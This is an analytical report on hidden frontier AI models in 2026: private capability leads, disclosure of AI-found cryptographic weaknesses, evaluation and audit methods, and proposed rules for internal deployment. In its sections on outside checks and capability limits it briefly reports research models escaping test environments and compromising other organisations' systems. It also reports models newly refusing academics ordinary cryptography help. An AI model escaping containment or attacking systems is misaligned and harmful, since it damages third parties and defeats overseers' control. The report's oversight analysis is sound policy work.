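Progress may also have sped up. Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Fable 5 scored 11.5 points less in June, so the pace was about 28 points a year. Five months is too short to establish a new trend, but if the faster pace is real, a month's lead amounts to twice as many points as before.

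| Lead | At 14 points a year | At 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 3 points | 6 points |
| 4 months | 5 points | 9 points |
| 6 months | 7 points | 14 points |

If a company has just released a model at Fable 5.2's level and has a private model 2.5 to 6 months ahead of it, the private model could score anywhere from 177 to 188. An outsider could narrow this range only by knowing both how long the lead is and how quickly the company's models are improving.

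A single score can also hide a large lead in one kind of task. Mythos Preview's lead in writing exploits, for example, mattered more to security teams than its average score did.

### Are hidden models getting further ahead?

In *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, August 2025), Acharya and Delaney argued that the gap between private and public models could widen. A company whose AI is good at research can use it to build the next model sooner. If it sells that AI, its competitors can do the same, so it has a growing reason to keep its best systems for itself and might never release some of them. Stix and colleagues made a similar argument a few months earlier and warned that the leading companies could use their models to extend their lead.

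Buck and Anders, however, think that competition pushes companies to release models sooner. OpenAI could hold GPT-4 back for seven months because no rival was close, and they doubt that it could wait that long now. Anthropic had by then announced Mythos Preview and did not plan to release it, which looked like a counterexample. They replied that Anthropic had at least published the model's results.

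Later events mostly support them. Anthropic began selling a Mythos-class model about three months after its staff started using Mythos Preview. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers for only 13 days, at the government's request. The two companies are still close competitors. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on the ECI, as Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). If either company stopped selling its best model for six months, it would probably lose many customers to the other.

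But Acharya and Delaney were right to expect that internal models would be the first to develop dangerous skills in hacking and biology, uses that Anthropic still blocks for the public. They also suggested treating the time before release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms could use the new models to find and fix flaws. Project Glasswing did much the same seven months later.

Their central claim, that the gap in capability is growing, could be true even if the waits before release have become shorter. If models improve by 14 points a year, a six-month lead amounts to 7 points, as does a three-month lead at 28 points a year. METR, which saw some of Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had before October 2025. If that continues, a company could release its models sooner than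 it used to and still have a larger private lead in capability.

The events of 2026 therefore support Buck and Anders's view of how long companies wait to release models, at least for the models outsiders know about. Those events don't settle whether private models are further ahead of public ones in capability than they were in 2025.

Buck and Anders also expect that competition could stop pushing companies to release their best models. If one company's AI sped up its research enough to give it a secure lead, the company would have less need to sell its best model. It might then offer the public only finished products that reveal little about the model behind them. Outsiders would know least about the strongest models during the period when those models were changing fastest. Government reviews could also delay releases, and competition can't shorten those reviews.

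### What Anthropic's staff expect

If Anthropic's staff were using private models far more capable than any on sale, they would presumably think more highly of today's AI than the public does. Sacher and colleagues' survey is a limited test of this. In August 2026, 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees answered mostly the same questions. They estimated when AI could do each of eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, as well as a skilled professional.

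The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean-language summary of the survey. They disagreed much more about the future. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

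Employees and the public gave similar answers about current AI, but this is weak evidence against a huge hidden lead. The question was whether AI could match a professional at broad tasks, so a private model could be much better than Fable at mathematics without changing anyone's answer. The survey also included employees from every department, some of whom may never have used the company's strongest model. The public could have given similar answers because they overestimate the AI they already have.

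It is hard to know how much of the disagreement about 2030 comes from private information. Staff at AI companies may have seen results that made them more confident, or they may have watched several generations of models improve up close. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company. Many employees presumably also own shares in their company, which could make them more optimistic.

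The two groups seemed to reason in similar ways. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues also put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model. The median American's answers implied economic growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1%. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to that difference.

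The 39% figure probably overstates how many Americans expect a Nobel-level discovery. Between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know" on each question, and the percentages exclude them. Counting them would lower the figure to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. The public respondents had also signed up to an online panel, so the sample missed adults who don't use the internet.

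The polling company Morning Consult put the same questions to 7,613 American adults in late September, after GPT-6 Astra came out at the start of the month. The share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%. The change is small and could have other causes, but it is what one would expect if some of the gap came from employees seeing new models earlier.

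## Disclosing and checking what restricted models can do

Outsiders have to work from dates, benchmarks and surveys because developers tell them little about their private models. A developer could tell them more, but attackers and competitors would read it too. A finding may be a fact about the model, such as how often it completes a simulated attack, or something the model has produced, such as a flaw in a widely used program. Leaving aside any legal duty to report it, the developer has five choices:

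| Choice | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Others need to check the finding or build on it, and no system in use is at risk | Attackers and competitors get it too |
| Publish a summary | People have to act but don't need the details | Nobody outside can check it, and rumours fill the gaps |
| Tell only those affected | A few organisations can fix the problem for everyone | The secret may leak, and anyone left out stays exposed |
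| Tell only a government | The response needs official authority or secret intelligence | The government may prefer to exploit the finding |
| Keep it | Nobody outside could do anything useful with it | Someone else may find it before anyone has prepared |

A developer can change who it tells over time. With software flaws, for example, Anthropic tells the maintainers first and publishes the details later. This suits software because only a few people need the details to fix a flaw, they can often fix it within weeks, and everyone else only has to install an update.

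Complete silence about a discovery is hard to defend when other developers' models will soon be able to make it too. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so they will probably soon be able to find most of the same software flaws. Silence about a new training method is easier to defend, because disclosing it would help competitors and few other people need to know about it.

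### The cryptography findings of 2026

Cryptography protects messages, payments and software updates with mathematical problems that should be too hard to solve without a secret key. RSA, one of the most widely used systems, relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. A powerful enough quantum computer could find those factors, so the US standards body NIST has published "post-quantum" standards that rely on different mathematics. Nobody has built such a computer yet, but organisations are slowly moving to the new standards.

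In 2026 AI models found weaknesses in several cryptographic systems, and their developers did not treat all of them alike.

| Finding | Danger to systems in use | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on HAWK and a reduced form of AES | None | Anthropic published them in July |
| A quantum attack on lattice-based standards | None in practice | Anthropic showed it to outside cryptographers and the US government, then published it in November |
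| Weaknesses in some current cryptography | Not immediate, according to the companies | Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government, then published a short statement in December |

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the July attacks, which researchers found with Mythos Preview. One attack was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other was on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, that had fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Neither attack threatened a system in use, so Anthropic had little reason to hide them.

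Publication also let outsiders check the results, which was much easier for the HAWK attack than for the AES one. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack takes only a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers keys and signs messages. The AES result is a subtle speed-up that nobody can confirm just by running a program. A computer-checked proof helps, but human experts still have to confirm that the theorem is the right one to prove.

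According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, Anthropic showed its November findings to the government and to a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group. It then published four papers on a quantum algorithm that attacks the mathematics behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards. The attack would need an astronomically powerful quantum computer, but it still matters to people choosing encryption that has to last for decades. They could not have taken it into account if Anthropic had kept it secret.

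#### What the companies withheld

The remaining weaknesses are in cryptography in use today. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current systems, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption.

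Three days later the companies confirmed the discoveries in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They also said the post-quantum standards did not share the weaknesses. They did not disclose which systems were affected, how they had found the weaknesses or exactly when.

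A weakness in the mathematics of encryption is much harder to fix than a bug in Firefox, because no single maintainer can patch it. Banks, governments and phone makers all have to replace the encryption in their own systems. Telling only those affected would mean telling almost everyone. Replacing the encryption also takes years, far longer than the 90 days for which a software flaw is usually kept secret.

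A common rule of thumb helps an organisation decide when to start. Its data is at risk if:

years the data must stay secret + years needed to replace the encryption > years until someone can break it

A hospital that must protect its records for 20 years and needs three years to switch to new encryption should start now unless it is confident that its current encryption will hold for 23 years. The 20 years matter because an attacker can copy encrypted data today and decrypt it later. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose.

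The December statement gave people a reason to hurry but little help estimating the last number in the formula, because "not an immediate threat" could mean two years or fifteen. The companies' plans are a better clue. Both had expected to replace their own encryption several years from now, but they have moved that up to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. US agencies have until 2035 to replace theirs, although the most important systems are due by 2030 or 2031.

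The missing details also caused confusion. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes online fears that RSA was completely broken and that banks had only days or weeks left. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the threat, while cryptocurrencies plunged. Some of the most useful reassurance came from two anonymous sources, who told the *Financial Times* that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, the version that protects most websites and online banking (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

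The companies had a strong case for withholding their methods, because a method would directly help an attacker and defenders don't need it to switch standards. Their case for not naming the affected systems looks weaker. Naming them would show attackers where to look, but only a handful of systems protect most internet traffic, and a capable attacker would probably try them all anyway. A bank with too few engineers to replace everything at once could use the names to decide what to replace first.

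The public also has no way to check the statement. A company that could break RSA could prove it by factoring a number chosen by an outsider, without revealing its method, but it could not demonstrate a theoretical weakness this way. The companies could still have published a cryptographic hash of their findings, as Anthropic did for unpatched software flaws, so that people could later confirm what the companies knew on 5 December.

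#### The reported request to pause

On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency reportedly wanted any further work to go through a small team that coordinated closely with it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports that the Trump administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether every company complied. These accounts rest on unnamed sources. On 8 December the NSA disputed them and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

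The companies did not mention a pause in their statement, but OpenAI had reportedly set some limits itself. In mid-November its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

There are decent reasons for a pause. VandeHei writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress. They had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials worried that China might steal the work, and a company that stops its research at least creates nothing more to steal.

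Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argued against slowing down. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, separates caution about disclosing a discovery from caution about making it. She wants companies, security agencies and cryptographers to coordinate, and to allow time for fixes before publication. But she doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain a mathematical discovery. People trust a cryptographic system because experts have tried hard to break it and failed, so stopping the attempts would leave them with less reason to trust it. (She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest in the subject.)

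Her point about containment is less certain over a few months. If only two or three companies have models that can find such weaknesses, a pause might delay the discoveries. But a six-month pause covers only a sixth of a three-year move to new encryption. The government's December warning also came out of this research, so an earlier pause might have led organisations to start replacing their encryption later.

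The companies quoted Goldwasser's argument approvingly but have adopted only part of it. They want to keep testing their own models, and are adding safeguards that stop those models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026), Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, reports that frontier models have begun to refuse colleagues ordinary academic help they would have given weeks earlier. Goldwasser's case depends on open inquiry and independent review, and academics now have less access to the best tools for both. A verification programme like the one for biologists might help them.

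Grubbs fears that the restrictions could give the NSA the control over public cryptography research that it has sought at various times for half a century. Ball's worry about governments' mixed motives also applies to the NSA, because it both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones.

The NSA's conduct is somewhat reassuring, because an agency that wanted to exploit the weaknesses for as long as possible would be unlikely to urge people to replace the affected encryption. It also warned the public sooner than the companies expected. But private talks had been going on since the summer, and most people who relied on that encryption, including those in other countries, did not know about them.

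### What outsiders can find out on their own

Without the companies' disclosures, outsiders would have struggled to learn about these weaknesses. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, Thorsten Holz makes a similar argument about safety incidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened.

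He slightly overstates the case, because the victim of a break-in may notice it, and at least one did. A victim still can't easily tell that the intruder is another company's test model, or see what instructions the model had. Outsiders can also learn more once a company has admitted an incident, and METR has since carried out a brief independent investigation of one of the incidents. But an investigation can begin only after somebody knows about an incident, so a company that said nothing might never face one.

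### What model reports leave out

Most outsiders learn about a model from its system card, also called a model report. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined three of the most detailed reports, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They checked the reporting on tests of chemical and biological knowledge against STREAM, a checklist of what a reader needs to know to judge such a test.

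Of the 23 criteria they counted, at least one report fully met eight, and at least one partly met another eight. None of the reports met the remaining seven. The most important omissions were:

- **Sample questions.** The Claude report described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but showed none of them. A reader could not tell whether they tested simple recall or the ability to plan.
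- **Elicitation.** None of the reports fully described how the testers had tried to get the best performance out of the model, for example through instructions, tools or repeated attempts. A model may look harmless because the testers didn't try very hard.
- **Conditions for being wrong.** No company specified concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion about the model's abilities.

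The format of a test can hide differences between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, in which the models picked one correct answer from a list. When the test's creators later asked for all the correct answers, which is harder, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's version may have been too easy to show the improvement.

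Google's report compared Gemini with earlier Gemini models but not with people, so readers could see that the model had improved but couldn't tell whether it matched experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and possibly matched them on the rest.

The three reports came out before STREAM did, and companies may have improved since. The STREAM checklist has become more useful now that one model can have several versions, because it also covers which safeguards were on during a test. A cybersecurity score for Fable would badly mislead readers without that information, since Opus 4.8 handles most of the tasks.

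### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Even with better reports, readers would still be relying on the developer's own tests. An outside evaluator can write different questions, but if it sends them to the developer, the developer could train a model on them. If the developer sends the model to the evaluator instead, the weights might leak.

Leaked questions can distort a score a good deal. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions on a 200-question test but has memorised the answers to 50 of them:

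50 + (0.60 × 150) = 140 correct answers, or 70%

In August 2026 Google tried a way around this problem with Singapore's AI Safety Institute and three other organisations, as Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. They tested a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential questions. Google could not see the questions, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. The pilot used confidential computing, which generally works like this:

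1. The developer encrypts the weights and the evaluator encrypts the questions. Each keeps its own key.
2. They agree on a program that will put the questions to the model and score the answers.
3. The program starts inside an enclave, a sealed part of a computer designed so that even the machine's operator can't read what is in its memory.
4. The enclave produces a signed record, called an attestation, of exactly what software it is running.
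5. The attestation goes to both sides' key systems, which release the keys only if the software is the agreed program.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights and questions, runs the test and sends out only the agreed results.

The main advantage over a contract is that the evaluator doesn't have to trust the developer's promise not to look at the questions. The evaluator can also reuse them on later models, which makes comparisons over time more reliable. The method would suit tests with sensitive content, including the US government's classified benchmark.

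An attestation can show which program ran, but not whether the developer supplied its strongest model. An evaluator who sees only the answers can't examine the model's internal activity, and a badly designed test will underestimate the model's capabilities even if the enclave keeps the questions secret. The pilot ran on Google's cloud, so the evaluators still had to trust some of Google's technology. It also tested Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. Outsiders would learn much more from a test on an unreleased model about whether companies will accept this kind of check when they have something to hide.

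### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders need to see inside a company to know how fast its private models are improving. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks, those with a clear measure of success, was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. It thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

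Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers, so readers got the estimate without most of the best evidence for it. They can check it roughly against Anthropic's ECI scores, which rose faster between June and November. That fits the estimate, though the index measures something broader.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and said the report understated the acceleration. On 10 November Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold its safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

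METR has disagreed with Anthropic before, which makes its reviews more credible. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its claims about automated research. It thought the small staff survey behind those claims provided little evidence, partly because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also said the report did not account for the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work.

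The reviews differ in how they deal with missing evidence. METR (2026) saw an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, and covered the redactions in its review. The February report relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see, and METR said it had not judged whether leaving this material out was appropriate. A reviewer who has seen the hidden evidence can tell readers whether the conclusion follows from it, but readers also need to know whether the company had a good reason to hide it.

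### How much an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to clarify how much anyone can conclude from an outside review.

| Level | What the auditors do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine particular systems for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, recommended for frontier AI in general |
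| AAL-2 | See more private information, rely less on the company's word and consider risks across the whole company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less on trust across the company's systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Check continuously and can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's November assessment probably belongs at AAL-1, with some features of AAL-2. It used private data and covered research across the company rather than a single model. But it was a one-time review that depended on Anthropic's cooperation. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) acknowledges that METR's practices at the time would not have been reliable if a developer had tried to game the review. Neither review could prove that Anthropic was completely honest, although it may have been.

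An audit's level affects what it can reveal about hidden models. An AAL-1 audit can establish that a model is at least as capable as the auditors found it to be, but like an early tester's report, it can't rule out a stronger model that the company hasn't mentioned. To rule that out, auditors would need to account for all the company's activities. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to records of how a company uses its computing power. These could help because a large training run needs a huge number of chips, so an unexplained gap in the records would be a warning sign.

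Audits also go out of date quickly. An audit of Anthropic in early June would have missed the safeguards added to Fable 5 a few weeks later. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and to withdraw the conclusions automatically when those conditions change.

Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations, including METR, that do this kind of testing, so they have an interest in more demand for it. Higher levels would also require more money and staff time from developers. For a small company whose models are well behind the frontier, an AAL-2 audit could easily cost more than it was worth.

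### Keeping details from attackers and competitors

Developers can reasonably object that full disclosure would help attackers, who could immediately use a published exploit, jailbreak or method for weakening a cipher. But people who want to know what a model can do rarely need any of these. AISI's success rates for Mythos Preview, for example, indicate its capabilities without explaining how to break into a network. STREAM also lets a company omit dangerous details and still meet a criterion if an outside party confirms the information.

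Sometimes disclosing a result alone gives others a clue. Once two companies say that AI has found weaknesses in current cryptography, others know that it is worth looking for them. Disclosure carries that risk, but people can't protect themselves from a danger they haven't heard of. The companies accepted the risk in December, although they disclosed little beyond the result itself.

Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence is harder to judge. Details about how AI speeds up research could well help competitors, and a closer race might lead everyone to take less care. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered. The reviewer could help by explaining what kind of information each redaction covers and how much the conclusion depends on it.

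Redactions could also expire. If competitors catch up within a year, most of what Anthropic removed in November 2026 will be little use to them by the end of 2027, and METR could publish it then. Some evidence, such as a way to weaken a cipher still in use, would have to stay secret longer.

A company can give an auditor full access without publishing everything. Companies already show confidential records to financial auditors and let hired testers attack their networks. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which the board, executives and sometimes regulators get the complete report and the public gets a redacted one. For the most sensitive material, a few members of the audit team could read it at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement.

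The public then has to trust the auditors, who join the small group of people who know what the restricted models can do. Developers usually negotiate a separate contract with each evaluator and can influence what it tests and publishes. An evaluator that needs the company's permission to test its next model may hesitate to criticise the current one. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry.

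Independent experts could have helped with the December cryptography findings as well. Anthropic had already asked the Cryptography Incident Review Group to review its lattice results before publication. The same group could confidentially examine the undisclosed weaknesses and tell the public whether "not an immediate threat" is a fair description. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned consulting the US government but no one else.

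## Comparing proposals for rules on access

The models that found the cryptographic weaknesses were unreleased, but AI law mostly covers models that companies offer to customers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how three sets of rules and one proposed law treat a model that only its developer's staff use. All four create some duties, but none gives officials a reliable way to learn that such a model exists.

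### What the law requires for unreleased models

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Duties for a model used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its voluntary code of practice | Duties began in August 2025, with enforcement due from August 2026 | Probably covered once staff use it for real work. The developer assesses and reduces serious risks throughout the model's life |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The developer reviews the risks before extensive internal use and sends the state a confidential summary every quarter |
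| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 | Nearly the same as California's, and large developers also have to register |
| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | A Senate bill from September 2025, not law | Developers would hand over code, training data and weights on request |

Neither state law lets officials stop a release, according to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*. The federal bill would let them, but it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current two-year term ends in early January.

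It is often unclear whether these rules apply to an internal model. California's duties begin when a company uses a model "extensively", a word the law doesn't define. If a company's programmers had tried a new model for a month, the company and a regulator could disagree in good faith about whether that was extensive. The EU Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, unless it built them solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this covers most general-purpose models that staff rely on, but their reading is untested. The federal bill would ban developers who had broken its rules from deploying a model, but it defines deploying as giving access to someone outside the company. The ban would therefore not affect a company that never planned to release its model.

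The rules also work best for a product that stays the same after its assessment. Staff can retrain an internal model every day, connect it to new tools or make several versions of it, and the company largely decides which changes are big enough to report. Suppose it compares each update with the one before and reports only those that add at least five points to the model's score on a hacking test. Ten updates of four points each would add 40 points without a report. Comparing each update with the last reported version would close this loophole, because the second update would be eight points above that version and would have to be reported. California's quarterly summaries might reveal the change, but up to three months late.

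Finally, officials can't ask about a model they don't know exists. The US Energy Department could demand a model's weights under the federal bill, but it would first have to know which company to ask. New York's register will list the large developers but not their internal models. California gets summaries without the test data behind them, so it has to trust the company's account. In the EU, companies file detailed reports when they put a model on the market, but for purely internal models regulators mostly see a general description of the company's safety procedures.

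All three sets of rules require companies to report serious incidents, within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, but these reports come only after something has gone wrong. California also protects certain employees who raise concerns, and they may be the most likely source of early warnings. Regulators in some other dangerous industries get information sooner. The US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants, and drug companies submit their plans before they test drugs on people.

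Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on how a company uses a model, such as whether it relies on the model's work or runs it with fewer safeguards. Such duties would match the danger well, but officials would again depend on the company's description. A limit on the total computing power used to run the model would be easier to check, though a harmless model doing a lot of routine work could exceed it.

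### A legal power to block releases

Within five weeks in the summer of 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a call for regulation, Axios reported. OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about whether anyone should be able to stop a model's release. OpenAI proposed an evaluator without that power, while Anthropic would let the government block or reverse a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

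Anthropic (2026) set out its version in a document called the Advanced AI Framework. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. They would also publish a risk report every six months and give an independent evaluator their most capable models and the unredacted report. A government agency could act if:

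1. the developer had not published the required reports or completed the evaluation
2. the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough
3. the evaluator had too little time or access
4. the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards

The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic lists several restraints on the agency that lawmakers could combine. The law could require the agency to go to court, forbid it to act on its own view of the risk, and make it treat equally capable models alike. An emergency order could take effect at once but lapse if no court upheld it.

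Critics can cite the June ban as a reason not to give governments this power. The administration that banned Anthropic's models was in a dispute with the company, and the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that officials can use reviews and export controls to discipline companies they consider disobedient. The best reply is that the government already had a blunt power in export controls and used it with little evidence, whereas this law would require specific grounds and a judge. But the framework would leave export controls in place, so officials who found the new process too slow could still use them unless Congress limited them too.

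A more practical difficulty is that most of the evaluators the law would depend on don't exist yet. Anthropic admits this, but would still make developers hire one within six months of the law passing. Just Security would have regulators test models themselves and pause a release if the danger crossed a set threshold. It considers California's threshold of 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage a reasonable one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *After Mythos* calls for developers to write a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough for a particular use, with the evidence and assumptions set out. Because the developer has to show that the model is safe, missing evidence counts against a release, whereas Anthropic's fourth ground requires somebody to find a danger first.

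Companies' own decisions about release have also been disputed. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, OpenAI gave its GPT-5.3-Codex model a "high" cybersecurity rating and then released it without safeguards that some critics thought the rating required. However, the group concedes in the same article that rules for individual developers can't stop abilities from spreading through published research, open weights or distillation. A small company that released a dangerous open-weight model might also fall below the revenue and spending thresholds that Anthropic proposes.

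### Published criteria and a right of appeal

A power to block releases doesn't help a hospital supplier that can't get access to a restricted model. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Lie objected that a private company with limited staff and expertise was deciding which infrastructure got defended first. They asked for funded access for academic and civil-society researchers, independent audits, and mandatory publication of overall performance figures.

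They did not draft a law on who gets access, but one that answered their objection would probably require developers to publish their criteria, decide on applications within a fixed time, give reasons and allow appeals to an outside reviewer. The criteria could follow a tiered scheme such as differential access. Current programmes already publish many of their requirements, so the main change would be the right to appeal.

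Appeals need not be expensive. Suppose 200,000 organisations apply, developers reject 10% of them, and a fifth of those appeal:

200,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 4,000 appeals

If one reviewer can handle 200 cases a year, 20 reviewers would be enough.

Attackers could appeal too, and could learn from the reasons for a refusal how to apply more convincingly next time. A reviewer who overruled the developer might also give access to someone dangerous and leave the developer to take the blame. The law could reduce both risks by keeping fraud checks secret and limiting appeals to questions such as whether an applicant's work is important enough. The reviewer could have the power to make the developer reconsider an application, but not to make it grant access. This remedy is weak, but an applicant that competes with the developer would at least get an opinion from someone with no commercial interest in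 the decision.

### Oversight of use inside companies

Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts and found that most could be read to cover internal use, because their use of "deploy" often covers more than public release. They didn't want to rely on such readings, so they proposed arrangements that companies could adopt themselves, borrowing from industries that handle dangerous germs, chemicals and pesticides.

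Before staff used a highly advanced model, the company would test it for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Employees' access would depend on what they needed, and they might need security clearances. A board would supervise decisions about internal use, and a separate team would check whether staff followed the rules. The company would write a system card before internal use began and share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. It would also plan with governments for emergencies. In return, governments might help with energy supplies and security.

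A board paid by the company may be reluctant to stop the company's most valuable project. Competition adds to the pressure, because a developer that waits for its board may fall behind one that has no board. Sharing the system card with the government would partly help, since a company would find it harder to ignore its board if officials had read the same test results. Board review would work much better as a legal duty, which would bind rivals too. The duty could start when the company begins to rely on the model's work, so that occasional experiments don't need a board meeting.

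This is the only proposal aimed mainly at what a developer's staff do with a model before anyone else has it. It is important for research because one internal model may help build the next. But the public would learn very little, and giving officials more information will not reassure anyone who distrusts the government's motives.

### A shared limit on how capable models become

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman argue for limits on the models themselves, restricting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes two principles. The limit can rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer must show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each threshold. The first threshold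 would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

OpenAI argues that companies have to share the limit, because otherwise the careful ones fall behind. According to Constantin, OpenAI says it hurt its competitive position in September when it stopped work on its strongest models because an agent had escaped from a test environment.

#### What perplexity measures

The companies would need a common scale. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed one a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text in pretraining, and that later methods mainly put that intelligence to use.

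Perplexity measures how well a model predicts. At each step the model gives every possible next word a probability, and the score depends on the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. (Models really work with tokens, which can be parts of words.) Suppose the actual words in a four-word passage had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8:

Perplexity = (2 × 4 × 4 × 8)^(1/4) = 4

The model's perplexity was 4, meaning it did as well as if it had faced four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use its natural logarithm, called the loss, which is about 1.39 here.

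#### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan also published the company's loss figures and described three problems with using loss as a limit.

The biggest problem is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), so a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

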